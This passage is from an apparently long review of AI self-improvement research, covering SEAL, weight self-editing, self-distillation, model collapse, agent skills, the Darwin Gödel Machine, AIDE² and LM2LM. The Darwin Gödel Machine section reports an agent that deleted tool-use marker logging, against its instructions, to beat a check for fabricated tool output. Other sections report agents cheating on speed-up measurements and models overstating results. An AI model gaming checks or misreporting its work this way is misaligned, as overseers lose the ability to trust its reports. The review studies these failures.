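| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the bare passage barely helped. The notes added no outside facts, but they put the passage's facts in a form the model could learn from. After two rounds of SEAL, the small model's notes were as useful as those of the much stronger GPT-4.1.

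Much of this gain may come from writing more. Asking the untrained model for a long list instead of just a list raised accuracy to 49.3%, above SEAL's 47.0%. Asking it to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4%. SEAL still helped when it started from these better instructions. It reached 55.6% with rewriting, but with the long list it added only 2.5 points by the end of the second round.

The second experiment used ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Here the self-edit was a choice of settings, made by a small Llama model: whether to add rotated, resized or repeated versions of the examples, how fast to learn, how many times to go over the data, and which tokens to train on. After practice on 11 puzzles, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 8 new ones. Updating the model with them led to the right answer in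 72.5% of cases, compared with 20% before SEAL and none without any update. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, and settings chosen by people solved all of them. The experiment therefore tested the model's choice of settings, in only 40 attempts, and provides little evidence about its general ability to solve ARC puzzles.

SEAL comes closer than most of these methods to improving how a model improves itself, because it trains the model to prepare its own training. But further rounds soon brought only small gains. The method also needs a lot of computation. Scoring each self-edit means training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round on SQuAD used 50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three trials of each, or 750 small training runs, and took about six hours on two high-end processors. People also had to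 supply questions and answers for every passage.

When Zweiger and colleagues had one model learn passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell, though it never collapsed completely. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites old knowledge. SEAL's reward did not encourage the model to retain what it had already learned.

### Choosing weight changes without trying them

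A general objection to any system meant to improve its own weights is that useful changes are hard to identify without training. A model has hundreds of millions of weights or more, and the effect of changing one depends on all the others. Ordinary training finds useful changes by running the model on examples, comparing its outputs with correct ones and calculating how each weight contributed to the error. A system that skipped these steps would already have to contain the information they produce, and it is hard to see where that information would come from.

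Prediction can sometimes replace calculation. For example, AI programs predict how a protein folds without simulating the forces between its atoms, because they have learned from many known structures. Similarly, a model that had seen the effects of enough weight changes might learn to predict the effects of new ones.

SEAL offers some support for this reply. After hundreds of trials, the model had learned what kind of training material tends to help, and it wrote useful notes for passages it had never practised on. But it predicted only which text to learn from, and ordinary training still computed the weight changes. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, also relies on trials. In each round it applies 750 self-edits to copies of the model and tests every one.

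*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) was a stricter test that had a language model edit its own weights directly. WSP stands for weight-space programming, which treats weights somewhat like computer code. In an earlier experiment, GPT-6 Astra had examined Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and raised its score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. *Self-WSP* tested whether the small model could do this for itself.

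The model receives a list of 318 blocks of its weights, picks one or two, and reads some of their values and statistics such as the average. It then proposes a change, for example multiplying part of a block by a number. The system applies the change to a copy of the model and keeps the change only if the copy answers more practice questions correctly. The edited model then proposes the next change.

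In the best results, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. One edited model that scored 24.2% on MATH-500 differed from the original in only 16 numbers.

The model's edits and explanations seem to reflect almost no understanding of why the edits worked. When the list of blocks was in order, 62% of its valid edits were in the first layer, compared with only 2.9% when the order was random. In the edit behind one of the best GSM8K results (61.0%), the model read an average of −1.979 in one block and multiplied another block by that number. Its explanation was that this undid an earlier multiplication by the same number, which would have required division. The full explanation for another edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from a practice answer.

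Of 11,580 proposed edits, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated earlier ones or broke a stated rule. The system kept only 12% of the valid edits, and many of those it kept made the model worse on other questions.

Ling and colleagues then replaced the editor with random choices, using the version with the shuffled list. On GSM8K the best random search reached 32.8%, slightly above the 31.9% from self-editing. On MATH-500 self-editing did better, reaching 17.3%. Random search found no improvement there with the same number of trials, and reached 13.6% with about 70% more trials. The researchers have not tried random search with the ordered list, which produced the highest scores, so nobody knows how close random search could come to those scores.

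Small random changes can help this model because it often gets stuck repeating itself, and it runs out of space before finishing its answer on about 90% of questions. Any change that breaks the repetition can raise its score sharply, but few other models would be this easy to improve.

The objection holds for the small model. It found good changes mainly by trying many and using correct answers to choose among them, and it didn't get better at finding them. An editor that always used the original weights did about as well as one that changed along with the solver. Most of the runs that the researchers had chosen in advance as typical stopped improving after a few rounds.

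GPT-6 Astra's edits are harder to dismiss, although the simpler one, which set part of a layer to zero, did no better than the best random edits. The stronger one removed a direction that GPT-6 Astra had calculated from the small model's hidden states. With this edit, the small model scored 66.9% on GSM8K and 49.5% on MATH-500 in the new tests, far above its scores with any random edit. But GPT-6 Astra also had tools for analysing the weights, and it could check its edits on practice questions. Understanding a network can greatly reduce the number of changes a system has to try, but so far the system still has to test them.

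### On-policy self-distillation

Another method gives a model detailed guidance without testing whole updates. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the word probabilities of another, the teacher. In on-policy self-distillation both are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains extra information c, such as a worked solution, an error message or a relevant document. "On-policy" means that the student writes the text and the teacher only evaluates it. Training reduces

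average over attempts y of Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

where x is the question and KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. The teacher's side stays fixed during each update, so only the student moves.

In the problem about a shop that has 12 pencils and sells 5, suppose the student has written "12" and gives "+" a probability of 60% and "−" a probability of 40%. The same model, with the worked solution in its prompt, gives "−" 95% and "+" 5%. The divergence at this token is about 1.14, so training pushes the student towards "−", but it changes nothing at tokens where the two already agree.

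This is much more precise than the group-relative method, which gives every token in an attempt the same credit. The student can also learn from questions it always gets wrong. STaR's hints serve a similar purpose, but STaR trains the model on reasoning it wrote while it could see the answer. Here the student learns from its own mistakes, in situations that arise during its own attempts.

The method works only if the extra information makes the model better. A weak model may be unable to use a worked solution, and then the student learns nothing useful from the teacher. If the extra information is wrong, the student learns the error.

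A more subtle failure comes from the teacher knowing something that the student can't know. Suppose the student faces two kinds of question that look alike at first. In half of them approach A is right, and in the other half approach B is. The student starts with A 30% of the time, B 30% of the time, and a check to find out which applies 40% of the time. The teacher has seen the solution, so it chooses the right approach 90% of the time, the wrong one 5% and the check 5%. The student can't tell the cases apart, so the probabilities that minimise its average loss are proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's:

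- A: √(0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.21
- B: √(0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.21
- Check: √(0.05 × 0.05) = 0.05

These are about 45%, 45% and 11% when scaled to add up to 1. The student is no better at choosing between A and B, but it checks about a quarter as often. It has learned the teacher's confidence without the knowledge behind it. As a result, it does less of the checking that it needs on unfamiliar problems, though its shorter answers can look like progress. For the same reason, the student may learn to refer to a solution that is no longer in its prompt.

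The teacher can also drift. If it uses the student's latest weights, any flaw the student develops soon appears in the teacher and gets reinforced. A frozen copy of the original model avoids this, but its guidance stops improving. A compromise is to use a teacher whose weights are updated slowly toward the student's.

### Model collapse

"Collapse" has a narrower meaning when models learn by imitating generated text. In model collapse, each new model trains on the previous model's output, and the text gradually loses variety and rare details, even when training uses no rewards.

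Random sampling is enough to cause this. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of real text, and a model generates 1,000 words. The chance that the word never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, a model that learned its vocabulary only from that sample would never use the word, and neither would later models trained only on its output. Common words hardly ever vanish this way, so the rarest material disappears first.

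Variety can be measured as the chance H that two randomly chosen words are different. If each generation learns its word frequencies from n words written by the previous one, then on average

H(next) = H · (1 − 1/n)

With n = 100, only 37% of the original variety is left after 100 generations, and it keeps falling towards zero. Real training sets are much larger, so this effect alone would be slow. But people often set models to favour likely words when generating text, which speeds up the loss. If a model uses two words 70% and 30% of the time and its output squares the odds between them, the next model learns 84% and 16%, and the one after that 97% and 3%.

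Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. The later models became worse at predicting real text, but much less so when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in every round.

Real data help so much because they restore what the model has lost. If a tenth of each generation's text is new human writing, a word that has disappeared comes back as soon as the human text contains it. On average, the difference between its frequency in the model and in real text then shrinks by a tenth per generation. Keeping all the old text also preserves variety. If every generation adds 100 words to a growing collection and each model learns from the whole collection, the loss of variety in generation k is 1/(100k²), because the new words are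 a shrinking share of the total. Even when these losses are added together, about 98% of the original variety survives, however long the process continues.

If a model's generated sums are right 60% of the time, a successor that imitates them perfectly will also be right 60% of the time. But if a program filters out the wrong sums first, the successor can learn from only correct ones and become better than the model that wrote them. A model that filters its own output by how likely it seems has no such outside check, and may only speed up the loss of variety. Chen and colleagues similarly trace model collapse and the loss of diversity to improvement loops that rely on weak checks.

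Even a perfect filter can't bring back what the model has stopped writing, such as the rarer correct solutions that models lost in Song and colleagues' experiments. A long-running loop therefore seems to need both a reliable filter and a source of variety, such as old data, human text or new outside problems. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems to their system, whose strict filter kept it stable but eventually left it with almost nothing new to learn from.

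It is less clear whether model collapse explains R-Zero's decline. R-Zero's Solver learns from rewards for its answers rather than by imitating a fixed body of generated text, so the calculations above don't apply to it directly. Repeated questions and increasingly inaccurate labels could cause a similar decline by themselves. Adding a few human-written questions, but not their answers, in each round would help separate these explanations, because it would restore variety and leave the majority vote unchanged.

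## Systems that rewrite their own code or do AI research

Most of the systems described so far improve by changing a model's weights. An agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a command line, and it can also improve while the model stays the same. The harness is the code that connects the model to its tools, chooses what the model reads and checks its work. Because a harness is ordinary software, a coding agent can edit its own. Researchers can use this to build a practical version of the Gödel machine that relies on experiments instead of proofs, and to test directly whether the agent gets better at improving itself.

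### The test for recursion

A rising task score does not show that the improver has improved. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a swap test that can. Researchers make two copies of one starting system. The earlier improver works on one copy and the later improver on the other, with the same budget. The researchers then test both results on tasks that played no part in the process. If g(s, I) is the gain to expect when improver I works on system s, the later improver is better at s when

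g(s, I_later) > g(s, I_earlier)

An ordinary run never makes this comparison, because the system and its improver change together. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two systems, A and B, that both score zero, although B happens to be much easier to improve. The earlier improver works on A and the later one on B:

| | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | gains 0.1 (observed) | gains 0.1 (never tried) |
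| Starting from B | gains 0.8 (never tried) | gains 0.8 (observed) |

The two improvers are identical, but the two observed results alone would make the later one look eight times as good. An improver can also seem to be getting worse when it is getting better, because gains can shrink as a system approaches a perfect score.

Rising scores can also come from luck. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which makes any real difference, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. The latest of i equally good systems has a 1/i chance of holding the record, so the loop can expect to keep

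1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

of the changes. If luck typically moves a score by 2 points (one standard deviation), the recorded score will rise by about 5 points. A fresh test of the final system would show no gain at all.

A flawed check can have the same effect. In a robotics project that Chen and colleagues describe, the loop accepted only changes that passed several tests, yet the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The test for reaching an object used a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

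The same study examined 90 papers whose writers call their own systems recursively self-improving, 64 of them posted between the start of September and mid-October 2026. Of the 90, 26 claimed a better improver, but only 4 ran a swap test with equal budgets. A language model made the first pass and often erred, but an independent coder rechecked the improver comparisons, so the count of four is one of the study's more reliable results.

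The four tests gave some support for recursion. In a test of a system called MetaRSI, the original improver and an updated one each started from a copy of the same released system. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. In another test, a self-improved program called STOP was a better improver than the original when it ran on GPT-4, but not on the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

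A system can pass the test once without being close to an intelligence explosion, because its gains may shrink with each round. If the first round adds 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Evidence of runaway growth would need swap tests over many generations, with each new improver having a larger advantage than the one before.

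### Skills that agents write and reuse

The simplest way for an agent to build on its own work is to save it. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, wrote a short program for each thing it learned to do and stored the ones that worked so that later programs could call them. For example, a program for making a wooden tool could start by calling the one for collecting wood. The model's weights never changed, so all of the lasting improvement was in the stored programs.

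Skills have since become a standard format, a folder of written instructions that often includes scripts and reference files. The agent gets only a name and a short description until it opens the folder. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these folders help on 87 realistic tasks in fields from finance to natural science. It tested 18 combinations of model and harness with and without skills written by people. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. They helped most in natural science, by 28.8 points, and least in mathematics, by 9.7, probably because models have already learned more of what a mathematics skill would contain.

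With three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before starting the task. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some used up effort on the writing that they then needed for the task, and some followed wrong instructions that were stated confidently. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a drop of only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark. The size of the harm therefore depends on the models and the set-up, but neither version showed a benefit.

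Models can also damage good skills by rewriting them without feedback. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models to find problems in expert-written skills and improve the text, thirty times in a row. The models received no tasks, test results or comments. When agents built on the same models used the rewritten skills, their average pass rate on SkillsBench was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. On a set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 86% to 71%, the same as with no skill.

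To find out what the skills had lost, the researchers had each model write ten skills of its own from a one-sentence topic, without seeing the expert's version. They then split the expert's text into items, such as steps or commands, and counted how many of the ten contained each item. After thirty rewrites, 84% of the items that appeared in all ten of the model's own skills had survived, compared with 23% of those that appeared in none, so the models had mostly lost the details they would not have written themselves.

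Putting the expert-only items back recovered most of the lost pass rate on SkillsBench, about twice as much as putting back the other lost items. This is good causal evidence that losing the expert-only items lowered the pass rate. The loss fits the data processing inequality, since no outside information enters the loop. As in model collapse, the least typical material tends to disappear first. Guo and colleagues made better use of the comparison by leaving the expert's wording alone, marking the items that the model would not have written, and asking the agent to follow them exactly. This raised the pass rate by 4.8 points over the unmarked skill.

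Feedback makes model-written skills much more useful. *SkillAxe* (2026) had a model evaluate and revise its skills once, which closed 47 to 67% of the gap between model-written and human-written skills.

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, turned the procedure for improving skills into a skill itself, a "meta-skill". To improve an ordinary skill, their agent follows the meta-skill: it runs the skill on a task, works out from the record why the attempt failed, proposes one or two changes and tests them. A separate reviewer rejects any change that has no substance or that the agent never uses. The agent then applies the same procedure to the meta-skill, scoring it by how much the skills it produces improve.

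These are the pass rates on 83 SkillsBench tasks, all with the same model, GPT-6 Luna:

| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent without testing | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Improved with the original meta-skill | 55.9% |
| Improved with the refined meta-skill | 60.7% |

The last two rows come close to a swap test. Both versions of the meta-skill started from the same kind of blank template and could test at most four candidates per skill, and the refined version produced better skills. One of the changes it had made to itself was to accept a fix only if the agent had made progress on the failure in question, not merely because the new text mentioned that failure.

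The gain was uneven, with large improvements in media, mathematics and software engineering but small losses in three of the other five fields. The comparison covers only one step of refinement, so it can't show whether the refined meta-skill would be better than the original at refining itself. All the scores came from automatic checks, and Tao and colleagues deliberately kept the scoring out of the agent's reach.

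### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A skill changes what an agent reads. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, introduced, changes the agent's own program. It began with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
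2. The system analyses the parent's records from earlier tests and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a larger set.
5. Every agent that still works enters the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

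The archive matters because a change that lowers performance at first can make a later improvement possible. In the main run, the best agent's line of descent included two drops in score. The useful changes were mostly sensible engineering. The agents learned to replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

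After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test that uses real faults in public software. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, roughly doubled. The researchers also moved the discovered agents to models and tests that had played no part in finding them:

| Test | Starting agent | Discovered agent |
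|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent from the SWE-bench run | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent from the Polyglot run | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Most of these gains are too large and too widespread to be luck, though the last is modest.

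Zhang and colleagues also ran two controls. In the first, the original agent wrote all the changes, so the improver stayed the same. Scores rose early, then levelled off well below the full system's. In the second, the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, and it made very little progress on SWE-bench.

The first control shows that letting the improver change was useful over a whole run, but it doesn't settle whether the improvement was recursive. The two runs soon had different agents to work on, so the full system may have done better partly because it had reached agents that were easier to improve. A swap test would have avoided this problem by giving the original agent and a late one the same code to improve.

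The researchers assumed that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks will also be better at rewriting itself, since both are programming. Later work found that a higher-scoring agent isn't always better at rewriting itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by the performance of all its descendants instead of by its own score alone.

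*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts everything that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes as part of a system's improver. By that definition, the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite only part of its improver, because people had fixed the archive and the rules for choosing parents and testing agents.

In a side experiment, the system learned to defeat a check for made-up tool use. The model behind the agents sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and its result, including reports of passing tests, instead of running anything. The researchers asked the system to fix this. To detect the fault, they added special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran, then looked for imitations of those markers in the model's own text.

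One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with an honest solution. Another scored 2 after two changes by removing the code that recorded the markers, although its instructions said to leave the markers alone. The check looked for imitated markers, so it detected nothing once they were no longer recorded. The checking code was hidden from these agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see it. The researchers caught the cheating by reading the changes, which gets harder as agents write more code than people can review.

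### AIDE² and its ignition test

Programming exercises are only a rough stand-in for research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested agents directly on research tasks. Their system, AIDE² from the company Weco AI, has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent has a fixed amount of money to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and keeps a new version only if it gets better results.

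The research agent receives one set of scores as it works, while the outer loop evaluates it on private data. This makes it harder for the agent to succeed by exploiting quirks in the visible scores. The fixed budget also prevents it from improving just by using more resources.

In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two more runs kept two and four rewrites. The three runs kept an average of 4.3 rewrites, close to the 4.2 expected from luck alone in the calculation above, so the number of accepted rewrites alone is not evidence of progress.

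The tests on new tasks are much better evidence. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which had not come up during the run. On that benchmark, two of the discovered agents found nearly the same improvement in every trial, while the original agent and the human-built one each came close to it at most once.

The original agent always built on its best solution so far and reread its full history at every step. The final agent switches between five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and every fifth step it tries a different strategy on the current best solution. It also reads short summaries instead of the full history, which made its prompts up to 50 times smaller and left more of the budget for experiments. A new rule for choosing the final solution never changed the choice in any of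 the outside tests.

The final agent also cheated less, although nothing in the process rewarded this. The researchers asked agents to speed up small pieces of code, then measured how much of the speed-up remained when the code ran inside a real training program. The gains failed this check in 55% of cases for the original agent, 39% for the human-built agent and 32% for the final agent. A loop of this kind can also increase cheating, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's trick with the markers shows. One plausible reason for the difference is that AIDE² selected agents on private results, which an agent can't improve by exploiting the scores it sees.

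The improver was fixed in the main run, despite the paper's title. The human-built agent wrote all 99 proposals, using a stronger model than the research agents had. The loop improved the discovered agents but never used any of them as the improver.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate swap test, called an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first half of the run and had either that agent itself or the human-built agent improve it for 50 steps, with three runs each. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the discovered agent as the improver and 0.782 with the human-built one. The discovered agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to draw a conclusion.

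Matching two years of engineering is respectable, but it is not evidence of recursion. The test also left out the most informative comparison, which would have used the original research agent as an improver. Without it, the results can't show whether the rewrites made the discovered agent any better than its ancestor at improving agents. More runs would help, but the researchers say they would cost too much.

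### A model trained to propose experiments

The underlying model in AIDE² never learned from the experiments. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained Qwen3.8-27B to have better research ideas. The model reads about a small language model, how people currently train it and what earlier experiments found, then proposes a change to the small model's design or training. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, writes the code, and a real training run shows whether the change helped.

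Ordinary reinforcement learning would be far too expensive here. The researchers estimate that it would require 25,600 experiments and cost more than $16 million. One experiment on a model with 486 million weights takes about 45 hours on a high-end processor. Their method, LM2LM, instead has GPT-6 Sol predict the result of each proposed experiment using records of 100 real ones, and rewards Qwen according to the prediction.

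The prediction model can be wrong, and training pushes Qwen towards ideas that the prediction model overrates. To correct for this, the researchers paused three times during training to run the proposals with the highest predicted gains, and added the real results to GPT-6 Sol's prompt. This brought the total to 200 real experiments. In longer training without these corrections, the prediction model eventually picked the better of two proposals only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With regular corrections, the figure stayed above 60%.

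In one case, GPT-6 Sol wrongly expected that a certain change to the training of the model NanoChat would help. The share of proposals of this type rose from 30% to 79% without corrections but fell to 8% with them. The frozen reward probes described earlier had a similar weakness.

The researchers tested the trained model on tasks it had not seen, with four proposals for each situation and a real training run for each proposal. The table gives the average improvement for ordinary language models, measured in thousandths of a bit per byte of text predicted:

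| Model making the proposals | Average improvement | Proposals that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | −7.9 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 experiment records | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen after LM2LM | 17.1 | 39% |

The trained proposer also did best on diffusion language models, which fill in missing words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. When the researchers left one family of models out of training, the trained proposer still achieved more than twice GPT-6 Sol's average improvement on that family. On ordinary models, it beat GPT-6 Sol with experiment records in only 52% of situations, so its average lead came mostly from a few much larger gains.

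This result is the section's most convincing test of whether one improver is better than another. The trained and untrained versions of Qwen were given the same 78 situations, with the same number of attempts and the same model writing the code, and the trained version did far better. But the system did not complete a full cycle of self-improvement. People designed the training, and two stronger models supplied the predictions and the code. The models that improved were small ones trained from scratch, and none of them went on to propose the next experiments. An obvious next step would be to use LM2LM to improve the training of the next proposer, but Lin and colleagues present their work only as a possible path towards recursive self-improvement.

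### Whether the loop is closing

AI companies can go further than these experiments because they can change their largest models as well as the code around them. Anthropic still treats a fully closed loop, with no people in it, as a future stage. But a company's loop could start to speed up well before then if each model makes its researchers much faster at producing the next one.

The best argument that this could matter soon is that agents may become able to speed up the largest source of recent progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train,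 less than outsiders had usually estimated. Developing better algorithms takes ideas and code, and agents are already good at code. If they also become good at finding the ideas, they could improve algorithms faster without waiting for new data centres.

The experiments on agents give this some support. MetaRSI and Skill∞ both produced improvers that outperformed their predecessors from the same starting point, and LM2LM shows that a model can learn to choose useful experiments and apply that skill to unfamiliar models. A year earlier, the Darwin Gödel Machine offered only indirect evidence.

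Sceptics can point out that new ideas have to be tested, and Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In LM2LM, real experiments took so much computing power, even with small models, that the researchers had to rely on predictions, which went wrong without fresh results. An agent that thinks of ideas ten times as fast will not make progress ten times as fast if it has to wait for the same number of processors to test them.

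The gains in existing loops also tend to run out. Chen and colleagues describe a system for reading heart recordings in which successive rounds added 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points on outside tests. In a benchmark where agents improve training data, 78% of the searches that continued past their best score finished below it. By the logic of the swap test, falling gains do not prove that the improvers got worse, but an accelerating loop should produce rising gains.

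The most direct evidence for the sceptics is an experiment that the research group Epoch AI described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results, which would be a serious fault in a loop that relied on the models' own reports.

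This is compatible with LM2LM's success. Choosing a useful change to an existing training recipe is a narrower task than inventing a new method, and LM2LM had hundreds of real results to learn from. The experiment covers only one method, so it can't show how often models would fail at similar inventions. But it tests the ability that the argument from algorithmic progress depends on, and the models did far worse than people.

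Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but still did not fully solve the task. Their training data already included the human method, so some of their improvement may come from recalling it rather than discovering it. A fair repeat of the experiment needs a method too new to be in the models' training data, so researchers have to find another one for each new generation.
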